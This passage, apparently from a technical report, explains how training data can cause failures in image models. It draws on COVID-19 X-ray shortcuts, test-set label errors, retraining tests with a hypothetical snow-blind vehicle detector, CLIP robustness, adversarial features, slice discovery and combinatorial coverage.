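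They trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, separately on each dataset, then tested each model on unused X-rays from its own dataset (the internal test) and on X-rays from the other (the external test). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would have been useless on Dataset I, because a model that always answered "negative" would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

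| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The model trained on Dataset I scored 0.492 above chance on the internal test and 0.26 above on the external one, which is why DeGrave and colleagues say that half of its predictive performance disappeared. The result for Dataset II surprised them because they had expected data from one region to contain fewer shortcuts. But its positive and negative images still came from separate collections, made at different times and partly in different hospitals.

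The researchers tested several other possible causes of the drop on external data. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, showed the same gap. The labels might also have differed in meaning, since X-rays chosen for publication are more likely to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. When the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the external AUC of the model trained on Dataset II rose from 0.70 to 0.74, which is well within the variation between training runs.

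To find out what the models were using, they produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the predicted odds of COVID-19. The negative image's log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but its predicted probability was still almost 99 per cent, so the marker was not the only feature the model used. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an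 effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the predicted odds, although the probability stayed below 1 per cent.

These edits are strong evidence that the models responded to irrelevant features, but the published examples cover only a few images. The researchers' conclusion that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease is less certain. It rests on their finding that some shortcuts work in both datasets. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with an AUC of about 0.95 or more even on external images, and either feature could stand in for the diagnosis. If the models used such features, part of the external score of 0.76 was also due to shortcuts. A good score on external data therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts.

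These models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent" because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Later research suggests that careful curation removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up from 2023, examined four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. Both differences appeared in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but neither appeared in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated, though those may contain other shortcuts. Simply collecting more images does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025.

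Newer systems that predict many findings from one X-ray may have the same problem as the pandemic models. Some diseases tend to occur together, so a model can use the signs of one as a substitute for the signs of another, even if all the images come from the same hospital. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that adds a chosen abnormality to a real X-ray, and reports experiments indicating that state-of-the-art diagnostic models may rely on shortcuts. Because a second disease is real medical information, people are unlikely to remove it from the images as they might a side marker.

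### Defects in the test data

Test sets also have defects, which can make a model appear to fail when it hasn't or hide a real failure. The discussion so far has assumed that test results are reliable.

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse than it is, and they can also hide its failures. The vehicle detector scored 220 out of 400 in snow. Suppose it was actually right on 280 images, but in 60 of those the annotators had overlooked a vehicle that the detector marked correctly. The scoring software counts those 60 correct detections as false alarms, which lowers the score from 70 per cent to 55. But if the detector learned from labels by the same annotators, it may overlook the same vehicles they do. The software then counts each shared omission as correct, so the results don't show the failure.

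Such errors are common even in well-known test sets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used ones. The researchers used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong on average, so even a perfect model would score no more than about 96.7 per cent on a typical set. Correcting the errors did not change which models ranked highest, so they matter less for choosing between models than for deciding whether a detector meets a fixed requirement. They also matter more for small subgroups, since one wrong label among 20 images can lower measured accuracy by 5 percentage points.

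A test set can also be too similar to the training set, for example when both come from the same summer flights. The Department of Defense suggests testers verify that the test data are at least as diverse and complete as the data used to build the model, but two sets of summer photographs would pass that check.

Duplicates are harder to notice, because the test set does contain the condition. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose a test set has 400 snow images, and 300 of them are near-copies of training images. If the detector gets 297 of the near-copies and 55 of the 100 new scenes right, its combined score is 352 out of 400, or 88 per cent, well above the 55 per cent it scores on new scenes.

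The usual remedy is to keep all the frames from one flight in the same set. DeGrave and colleagues likewise kept all of each patient's X-rays together. Their internal AUC was still 0.992, because the differences between the hospitals appeared in both the training and test images.

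## When the data may be called the cause

The vehicle detector has only 100 snow photographs, they may all come from one flight, and the annotators may have missed many of the vehicles. Each of these defects is a possible cause of the detector's poor performance, but finding one doesn't tell engineers whether the detector would have performed better without it. Inspecting the data rarely answers that question, because a model's output depends on its training data in complex ways. In the 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense lists that dependence among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

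### A definition of cause

Saying that the data caused a failure is a claim about what would have happened with different data. In this sense, the data caused the failure if changing them in a stated way, while keeping the rest of the training procedure fixed, would reduce the failure on average over random seeds.

Let A stand for the rest of the procedure: the form of the function, the objective, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the software that prepares the images. D is the original dataset, D′ is the changed one, and s is the seed. Training produces a model whose error rate on subgroup g is err_g(A, D, s). The effect of the change is the difference between two expected errors:

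Δ_g = mean_s[err_g(A, D, s)] − mean_s[err_g(A, D′, s)]

Here mean_s is the average over all seeds the developers could have used. If the expected error in snow falls from 0.45 to 0.18, Δ_snow is 0.27, and the remaining 0.18 needs another explanation.

Because Δ_g compares two datasets, "the data caused the failure" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies a change to the data, such as correcting the labels on the snow photographs. The effect of that change also depends on the procedure A, since the same change may help under one objective and do nothing under another.

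A defect can accompany a failure without causing it. Suppose the engineers discover that one crew saved all the snow photographs with heavy compression, so the defect occurs exactly where the detector fails. When they replace these photographs with the uncompressed originals and retrain, the average score in snow rises only from 55 to 55.5 per cent, so the compression explains almost none of the failure.

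Data that repair a failure can mislead engineers about its cause. Suppose the detector fails to mark vehicles in snow only because annotators missed 60 per cent of the vehicles in the 100 snow photographs. If engineers add 2,000 correctly labelled snow photographs with as many vehicles in each, the missed share falls to about 3 per cent and the detector starts to mark vehicles in snow. They could conclude that it had too few snow photographs, when the cause was bad labels. To attribute the failure to a particular defect, engineers need to remove that defect and change as little else as possible. Here, they would correct the boxes on the same 100 photographs.

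Extra data can compensate for a fault outside the data. In the earlier example of the 12-bit camera, software scaled the images wrongly. Adding some of these wrongly scaled images to the training set could teach the detector to cope with them, although the software would still be at fault.

### The retraining test

Nobody can train a model with every possible seed, so engineers estimate Δ from a few runs. For the vehicle detector, the test has four steps:

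1. Train five models on the original 8,000 photographs, changing only the seed.
2. Train five more on the original photographs plus 2,000 new ones that show snow.
3. Train another five on the original photographs plus 2,000 new ones without snow.
4. Score all fifteen models on the same snow test images, none of which come from a flight that supplied training photographs.

| Training data | Scores in snow (%) | Mean (%) |
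|---|---|---:|
| Original | 47, 51, 55, 59, 63 | 55 |
| Original + 2,000 with snow | 78, 80, 82, 84, 86 | 82 |
| Original + 2,000 without snow | 50, 54, 58, 62, 66 | 58 |

Adding the snow photographs raises the mean by 27 percentage points. To estimate how much of this gain could be chance, the engineers compute the variance within each group of runs, which is the sum of the squared distances from the group's mean, divided by the number of runs minus one. The variance is (64 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 64)/4 = 40 for the original data and (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10 with the added snow. The standard error of the gain is therefore √(40/5 + 10/5), or about 3.2 points. Because there are so few runs, the 95 per cent interval extends somewhat more than two standard errors each way, from about 19 to 35 points. The interval accounts for chance in training but not for the choice of test images.

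With only a single run on each dataset, the apparent gain could have been anything from 15 points (63 to 78) to 39 (47 to 86), depending on the seeds.

The runs without added snow control for the amount of data. They average 58 per cent, so 24 of the 27 points come from the content of the added photographs, not their number. The other 3 points have a standard error of 4, so it isn't clear that the extra data helped. The control is slightly imperfect because it also reduces the share of snow photographs from 1.25 to 1 per cent. Adding 25 photographs with snow and 1,975 without would have kept that share constant.

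"Content" could still mean several things, because the 2,000 snow photographs also bring new vehicles, new terrain and perhaps better annotators. To find out whether the problem is a shortage of photographs or faulty labels, the engineers can train five further models on the original set with corrected boxes. If these models average 56 per cent, faulty labels are not the main problem. The engineers should also check scores outside snow, since a change that helps in snow could worsen performance elsewhere.

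All of this depends on being able to repeat the original training. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, call for developers of safety-critical systems to record the model structure, the training data and the training settings, including the initial parameters, learning rates and random seeds. If the records are incomplete, engineers may change the procedure without realising it. They can check for this by first retraining on the original data. If those runs average 75 per cent in snow instead of 55, something other than the data has changed, and the comparison with the fielded detector is no longer valid.

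### Why CLIP models are robust

Researchers have used the same logic to investigate why OpenAI's CLIP models were unusually robust. CLIP trains a model to match images with their captions, and OpenAI used it on 400 million images. Most models trained on ImageNet, the standard image benchmark, lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of its test set, whereas OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6. The reason was unclear because CLIP differed from earlier methods in several ways at once.

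Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes:

- the size of the training set;
- the kinds of images in it, which they call the training distribution;
- the use of captions during training;
- the use of text prompts during testing;
- the contrastive objective, which rewards a model for placing matching pairs close together and others far apart.

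Models that are more accurate on the original test set also tend to do better on changed ones, so the researchers compared models by effective robustness. This is a model's accuracy on the changed test set, minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same original score. For a model that scores 75 per cent on ImageNet, the usual 12-point loss predicts 63 per cent on ImageNetV2. If the model scores 69 per cent instead, its effective robustness is 6 points.

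To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained the same type of image network on these photographs, either with this text as captions or with ordinary class labels. Both versions had roughly the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's models. Starting with the text component of OpenAI's trained model improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

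They then did the opposite. They took a collection of 14.8 million Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness, and removed almost all the language. Their model first learned from the images alone, then learned classes from 1.7 million of them, which the researchers had labelled by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the changed test sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for CLIP trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

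The other factors contributed little. In more than a hundred tests with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive objectives gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNet photographs. Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size by citing earlier research in which randomly discarding training images lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. They concluded that the training distribution was the dominant cause.

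This is good evidence of the kind the definition requires, because the researchers varied the method on fixed images and then compared different collections of images. It is less specific than the retraining test for snow, because ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many respects and the experiments do not show which difference matters. Greater diversity in the Flickr collection is a plausible explanation, but Fang and colleagues did not vary diversity by itself. OpenAI's training set was proprietary, so the conclusion about its models is an inference from smaller ones.

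More recent results from medical imaging suggest that the conclusion does not hold for every kind of change. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed and changed the training objective. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which also penalises a model if very small, deliberately chosen changes to an image alter its output. On images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, adversarial training raised accuracy averaged over the classes from 24.89 to 45.78 per cent for tissue slides and from 27.72 to 60.90 per cent for retinal scans.

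The gain came with a drop in accuracy on clean images, from 88.55 to 76.08 per cent for the slides and from 82.90 to 72.60 per cent for the scans. On one of the five datasets, adversarial training did not give the best result under corruption. Mouton and colleagues used synthetic corruptions and images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while Fang and colleagues studied naturally occurring differences between photographs, so their findings don't contradict each other. But they show that "data determines robustness" is too broad a rule.

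### Models that differ only by chance

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models trained in the same way on the same data often fail differently, so training data does not always fully determine a failure. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind, which means ordinary test scores cannot distinguish between them.

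The researchers examined production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, and confirmed that the resulting models performed equally well on ordinary tests. They then ran stress tests, which measure performance on particular subgroups, under changed conditions or on edited inputs. In all these applications, the models performed differently from one another on the stress tests.

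D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, in which a shortcut improves predictions on the training data. In one example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. Any model that makes the best possible use of such data will use the marks, whatever its random seed.

Scores that vary widely between seeds, as the vehicle detector's do in snow, are a sign of too few examples. If all five detectors trained on the original data had scored close to 55 per cent, a structural failure would be more likely. Vinaykumar and Kamasani reported that the performance of rescue detectors collapsed in low light across three seeds, so an unlucky run probably doesn't explain the collapse.

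The data can still be a cause of failure when a model is underspecified. The seed explains why one detector scores 47 per cent in snow and another 63, but not why they average 55 in snow when they score about 97 elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues attribute underspecified failures to a lack of information in the training distribution, so more informative data might reduce them. In the retraining test, adding snow photographs raises the mean and cuts the standard deviation from 6.3 points to 3.2, although five runs per group are too few to be confident about the spread.

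Chance also matters for a single fielded model. If the unit had received the detector that scored 47 per cent, 8 points of its shortfall would be due to an unlucky seed. The developers could recover those points and perhaps a few more by training several models and choosing the one that scores best on separate snow photographs, but they could not reach 82 per cent that way.

More recent work is mixed on how much seeds matter. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, rely on earlier findings that many image networks reach very similar decision boundaries (which separate the inputs to which a model gives different answers) from different seeds. They caution that this may not hold where performance varies widely between runs.

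In their own experiments, they altered images to fool one network, then gave the altered images to four others that differed from it only in their seed. When no pixel value could change by more than 1 level out of 255, about 23 per cent of the successful alterations had almost no effect on the average output of the other four. With changes of up to 8 levels, almost no successful alterations were so specific to one network. Networks that differ only in their seed can therefore agree on most inputs and still make different errors. These errors came from a deliberate search on a standard benchmark, so the percentages do not measure how often such networks would disagree about snow.

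### Two defects that hide each other

The retraining test can miss a cause when two defects are each enough to produce the failure. Suppose the developers had in fact collected 2,100 snow photographs, but their cleaning program discarded 2,000 of them as too bright. Suppose also that the annotators missed 60 per cent of the vehicles in all 2,100. The average scores in snow might be:

| | Faulty labels | Corrected labels |
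|---|---:|---:|
| Program discards bright images | 55% | 56% |
| Program keeps bright images | 54% | 82% |

Correcting only the labels raises the score by 1 point, because the detector still has just 100 snow photographs. Changing only the program lowers the score by 1 point, because the detector now learns from 2,000 more photographs with missing boxes. Both differences could easily be due to chance. An engineer who tests the defects separately would therefore conclude that the data are sound, although removing both raises the score by 27 points.

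The definition handles this case if the stated change removes both defects. Testing every combination of two suspected defects takes four datasets, but ten defects would take 1,024, or 5,120 training runs with five seeds each. The engineers can often use fewer runs by first removing every suspected defect, checking that the failure shrinks, and then restoring the defects one at a time. Restoring only the faulty labels lowers the score from 82 per cent to 54, and restoring only the cleaning program lowers it to 56, so either defect alone is sufficient to cause the failure. This method can miss defects that do harm only in combination.

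### An imbalance that harms under one objective

The effect of a defect can also depend on the training objective. In the larger dataset described earlier, snow is rare but still has 10,000 examples. Suppose the detector, trained with the ordinary objective, scores 60 per cent in snow, and 86 per cent once the developers collect enough snow photographs to make up half the dataset. By the definition, the imbalance caused most of the failure.

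Suppose the developers had used an objective that gives snow half the weight, whatever its share of the photographs. The detector would then score 85 per cent on the original data and 86 on the balanced data, so the imbalance would lower the score by 1 point instead of 26. Both results are correct, because each holds for a different procedure A. If the unbalanced data are held constant, the choice of objective is also a cause, since changing it raises the score by 25 points.

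In some cases, whether a change counts as one to the data or to the objective depends only on how it is recorded. If the developers copy every snow photograph until it appears 79 times in the dataset, the average loss has exactly the same minimum as if they keep one copy of each and give it a weight of 79 in the formula. The two changes are mathematically equivalent, so who should have prevented the failure depends on what each team knew and what it could have changed at reasonable cost. Here, adding a weight to the code would have cost far less than flying more winter flights.

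### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, though a person would barely notice the change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this weakness comes from the data as well as the model.

Their argument concerns features, which they define as functions that compute a number f(x) from an image x. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each image. A truck's outline would probably be robust. A faint pixel texture that is more common in photographs of trucks might be useful but not robust. Ordinary training lowers the loss with any useful feature, whether or not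 it is robust.

To test whether such features exist, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary model on the images.
2. They altered each training image very slightly until the model assigned it to a different class, for example until it classified a dog as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered image with that wrong class, so that the whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person.
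4. They trained a new model on this dataset and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The new model was right 63.3 per cent of the time when the researchers had chosen the wrong classes at random, and 43.7 per cent when they had always replaced a given class with the same other class, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict the real classes.

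A reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), showed that other adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Nakkiran searched for alterations that would fool one model but not ten others trained from different starting points. These alterations fooled the target model 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained model only 0.8 per cent, whereas alterations made by the standard method fooled the new model 52.1 per cent of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his alterations, the model trained in it scored 2.5 per cent on correctly labelled images.

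Nakkiran also built an artificial task that, in his view, had no fragile features. A model had to distinguish all-black from all-white images with a little pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong. A simple classifier could have solved this task very robustly. But after a network fitted nearly all of the 10,000 training examples, including those with wrong labels, a tiny change to almost any test image could reverse its answer.

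Removing either the pixel noise or the wrong labels would have prevented this failure. Stopping the training after one pass through the data also prevented it. By the definition, both data defects and the length of training are therefore causes. The contributions of several causes need not add up to 100 per cent, because removing any one of them may be enough to prevent the failure.

The two sides disagreed less than the titles suggest. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted Nakkiran's examples and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples result purely from the dataset. They argued that removing bugs from models would not be enough, because models would still learn useful but fragile features.

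In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful those features are. They trained models on fragile features alone, using supervised learning and three methods that learn from images without labels. On CIFAR-10, the weakest of the four results was 31 per cent of the performance with normal images, compared with 79 per cent for robust features. They compare fragile features to shortcuts that work only for a particular way of learning.

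Crawford and colleagues repeated the original experiments and confirmed that models can learn from fragile features alone. They also repeated another test from the 2019 study, in which the researchers had rebuilt the training images to contain mainly robust features. This tests the causal claim directly, because it changes the data but keeps the ordinary training method. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 when an adversary can change each pixel value by a limited number of levels out of 255.

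| Training | No change | Up to 3 levels | Up to 8 levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt images | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |

Changing the data raised accuracy by 38.5 points against the smaller alterations but by only 1.3 against the larger ones. Changing the objective raised it by 79.5 and 60.9 points. The data are therefore a cause of this weakness, but the objective had a much larger effect at both levels. Crawford and colleagues found that models trained on the rebuilt images had begun using fragile features again, and argue that features depend on how a model processes its input as well as on the dataset. The 38.5-point gain is not due to the data alone, because building the new images requires a model that has already had adversarial training.

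Fragile features are also not a data defect in the usual sense, since the labels are correct and the patterns are real. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training removes them because an adversary can flip them, and each flip raises the loss that training is meant to minimise.

Fragile features may matter even when nobody is attacking the model. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies standard, unaltered test images on which adversarially trained models outperform ordinary ones, and presents evidence that fragile features mislead the ordinary models. If the same happens in aerial photographs, the vehicle detector could miss a truck even though its training set had no wrong labels or missing conditions for a reviewer to find.

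## Finding missing and under-represented data

The retraining test can confirm that a gap in the data caused a failure, but someone has to suspect that gap first. That was easy for the vehicle detector because the test team had recorded which images showed snow. Often nobody has recorded the condition that matters, so an investigator might have 400 wrong outputs from 10,000 images and no record of what those 400 images have in common.

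### From scattered errors to a suspected gap

The investigator can work in four steps:

1. Group the errors that look alike.
2. Name the condition that the images in a group share, and check that the detector does badly whenever that condition holds.
3. Compare how often the condition occurs in the training data and in the intended use.
4. Propose a specific change to the data and put it to the retraining test.

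Suppose that 168 of the 400 errors show patchy snow and 150 show a road. Patchy snow appears in only 280 of the 10,000 test images, so the error rate on those images is 60 per cent, compared with an average of 4 per cent. If 5,000 of the test images contain a road, the error rate on them is 3 per cent, so roads are not linked to a higher error rate. To make this comparison, the investigator needs to know how many images with each condition the detector got right, as well as the errors.

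Naming the group on which a model performs poorly makes the finding usable. *Where Does My Model Underperform* (2023), a study of how people interpret such groups, gives the example of a model with 35 per cent accuracy on all images of tennis rackets without people. This is more informative than knowing that the model has 30 per cent accuracy on some set of 20 images that an algorithm returned. An engineer can search the training data for rackets without people, or take more photographs of them.

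To compare the training data with the intended use, Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, suggest starting from the documents in which the US Army describes how and where it expects to operate a system. Suppose these imply that 3 per cent of the detector's images will show patchy snow. An engineer finds that 10 of the 100 snow photographs in the training set show it, or 0.125 per cent of all 8,000 images. Three per cent would be 240, so the engineer proposes adding 230. If patchy snow had already made up 3 per cent of the training set, rarity would be a poor explanation for the failure, and the engineer would check the labels next.

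The engineer could count the patchy scenes quickly only because the snow photographs already had a label. Without that label, an engineer who checked a random sample of 400 of the 8,000 photographs would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the 10 patchy scenes.

### Grouping errors automatically

A person can sort 400 images by hand but not 40,000, so researchers have written software for "slice discovery", which means finding subgroups (slices) with a high error rate. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for concept bottleneck models, which first estimate the probability of each concept on a fixed list, then compute their answer from those estimates alone. A model for aerial images might estimate the probabilities of "snow on roof", "visible shadow" and "wheel tracks" before deciding whether an image contains a vehicle.

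The inputs are the trained model and the validation images that it got wrong, together with the correct answer and the correct concept values for each image. The procedure is as follows:

1. **Select concepts.** The software sets each concept to absent and then to present, and measures how much the model's answer changes. It weights the two changes by the model's own probabilities, averages them over the errors in each class, and keeps the concepts with the largest effect.
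2. **Cluster the errors.** It converts the probabilities of the remaining concepts to log odds, so that each image becomes a list of numbers h. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which treats the images as if they came from m overlapping bell-shaped clouds.
3. **Describe each group.** It changes the concepts again and measures how much an image's group membership changes. The most influential concepts become the group's keywords, each marked as present or absent.
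4. **Rank the groups.** A group ranks higher if its members received the same wrong answer and lie close together.

In the clustering step, the probability that an image belongs to group j is

P(j | h) = α_j N(h; μ_j, Σ_j) / [α₁ N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + α_m N(h; μ_m, Σ_m)]

Here α_j is the overall share of group j, and N(h; μ_j, Σ_j) is the height at h of a bell curve with centre μ_j and spread Σ_j. Two extra terms in the loss favour groups whose members share both their true concept values and their predicted ones. This groups images on which the model made the same mistake, such as overlooking snow on a roof.

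The ranking also penalises small groups by multiplying the score by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the group's effective size and τ is an adjustable parameter. With τ = 20, a group of 60 keeps 95 per cent of its score, but a group of 5 keeps 22 per cent. Konforti and colleagues rank the groups partly because some reflect noise rather than a systematic failure.

They present the keywords as explanations of the source of an error, but that source is inside the model. If the model misses vehicles because it doesn't recognise snow on their roofs, somebody still has to find out why it never learned to. The method also cannot identify a condition that is missing from the concept list, and most detectors are not concept bottleneck models.

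Other tools cluster the internal representations of ordinary models. *VISLIX* (2025) compresses them to ten dimensions before clustering, and chooses two of its settings by how cleanly the clusters separate. Clean separation is weak evidence that the errors in a cluster have a common cause.

### How many of the groups are real?

Researchers often score these tools by Precision@10. The tool ranks the members of each group it finds, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to a group already known to cause errors. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 0.73 for their method on object detectors, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods.

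Their software starts from descriptions instead of clusters. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle at night, and adds others from captions of the dataset's images. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits each description on a scale from 0 to 1. The software keeps a description only if errors become more likely as the score rises. Zhang and colleagues added this check because a high error rate can also come from noisy grouping, or from a model that reports a condition the image doesn't show.

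The check is lenient because it uses the steepest slope among many short stretches of the data, and when the data are noisy, that slope is often positive by chance. The researchers also tried a rank correlation test, which requires a strong and statistically significant association.

The benchmark probably overstates how well all the methods perform. Three researchers defined 21 conditions under which detectors fail, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these conditions and to a similar list for image segmentation. The team then replaced every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer, which removed the scattered errors that produce false groups in practice.

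Precision@10 also doesn't measure what share of the groups a tool finds are spurious. Researchers usually compute it using only the found group that best matches each known one, so a tool can return dozens of meaningless groups without lowering its score. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) proposes the false discovery rate to measure this share, but calculating it requires a complete list of the model's real weaknesses, which is generally available only for artificial datasets. An investigator working on a real detector therefore has no reliable estimate of how many groups are spurious.

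The software selected the group for its errors, so the error rate on the original images is biased upwards. Testing the detector on new images guards against this bias. If it also misses vehicles in 58 per cent of 200 new images with patchy snow, the weakness is real, but if it misses them in 5 per cent, the original result was probably due to chance.

### Combinatorial coverage

An investigator can also list the combinations of conditions that a dataset lacks, even before anyone has trained a model. The idea comes from software testing, where, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) notes, combinations of two, three or four components account for most faults. Accidents can also involve several conditions at once. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues,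 2024) gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck.

A factor is a recorded property of an image, such as the height of the camera. Let U_t be the set of all possible combinations of values for t factors, and D_t the set of those that occur in dataset D. Combinatorial coverage is the share that occurs:

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

Set-difference coverage compares two datasets, for example training data S and test data T. It is the share of the combinations in T that are missing from S:

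SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

The measure is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test data and 1 if they contain none, so a high value is bad despite the name.

Suppose the vehicle detector's data have three factors with two values each: snow or no snow, a white or dark vehicle, and a high or low camera. Each of the three possible pairs of factors has four combinations of values, for a total of 12. All 100 snow photographs come from one high flight over dark vehicles.

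| Factors | Pairs in the training data | Missing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ground and vehicle | no snow + white, no snow + dark, snow + dark | snow + white |
| Ground and camera | no snow + high, no snow + low, snow + high | snow + low |
| Vehicle and camera | all four | none |

The training data cover 10 of the 12 pairs, so CC₂ is 0.83. A complete test set contains all 12 pairs, 2 of which are absent from the training data, so SDCC₂ is 0.17. Separate counts of snow photographs, white vehicles and low flights would have shown no gap, because every individual value occurs in the training data.

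The share of images that contain a new pair can be much larger or smaller than the share of pairs that are new. If the 400 snow images in the test set are split equally among the four combinations of vehicle colour and camera height, 300 of them contain at least one new pair.

Missing pairs can also explain why a model learns a shortcut. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes a classifier that was meant to separate huskies from wolves but responded to snow. A saliency map revealed the shortcut, which the classifier had learned because the training data lacked huskies in snow.

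### Aircraft in two halves of California

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set-difference coverage to help predict how a model trained on one dataset would perform on another. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, had already presented figures for an example in which a model had to decide whether an image contained a plane. About 22,000 images came from Southern California and 10,000 from Northern California.

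The factors needed no human labelling. The researchers computed 12 colour statistics for each image, such as its average redness, and sorted each statistic into three levels. Pairing every level with "plane" or "no plane" gave 72 possible pairs. The southern images contained 60 of these and the northern images contained 67. Only 1 southern pair was missing from the northern images, but 8 northern pairs, all involving planes, were missing from the southern images.

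The difference in coverage matched the difference in performance. A model trained on the south had an accuracy of 93 per cent on the north, 5 points below the target. Lanus and Freeman (2025) report in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that accuracy didn't drop when a model trained on the north was tested on the south. This is a single pair of regions, so the match could be a coincidence.

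The researchers then added 157 northern images to the southern training set, choosing ones with combinations of five factors that the set lacked. Accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 97 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when they added the same number of random images instead.

That advantage is less impressive than it looks, because the chosen images were no longer in the test set. If a model would have got all 157 wrong, removing them from about 10,000 test images would raise its score by roughly 1.5 points without improving the model.

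### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper with the same title as the 2024 presentation, ran a more controlled experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. Each image had four factors:

- the digit;
- whether the digit contains a closed loop;
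- the density of the ink, in four levels;
- the image's region in a space learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and then reconstructs them.

Four factors give each image six pairs of values. The researchers called an image covered if all six occurred in the training data.

| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
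|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15° | 95% | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 44% | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 17% | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

The network did much worse on uncovered images than on covered ones at the same angle, so the amount of rotation cannot explain the difference. But it got only 21 per cent of the covered images right at 90 degrees, which shows that a model can do badly on an image even when the dataset contains every pair in it.

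Set-difference coverage was less informative as a summary of a whole dataset. The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose from 0.04 to 0.28 as accuracy fell. The share of pairs in the rotated images missing from the training data, the direction used in the snow example, stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 with no clear trend. The vehicle detector's SDCC of 0.17 therefore does not predict its accuracy. The list of missing pairs is more useful, as is a separate score for the images that contain them.

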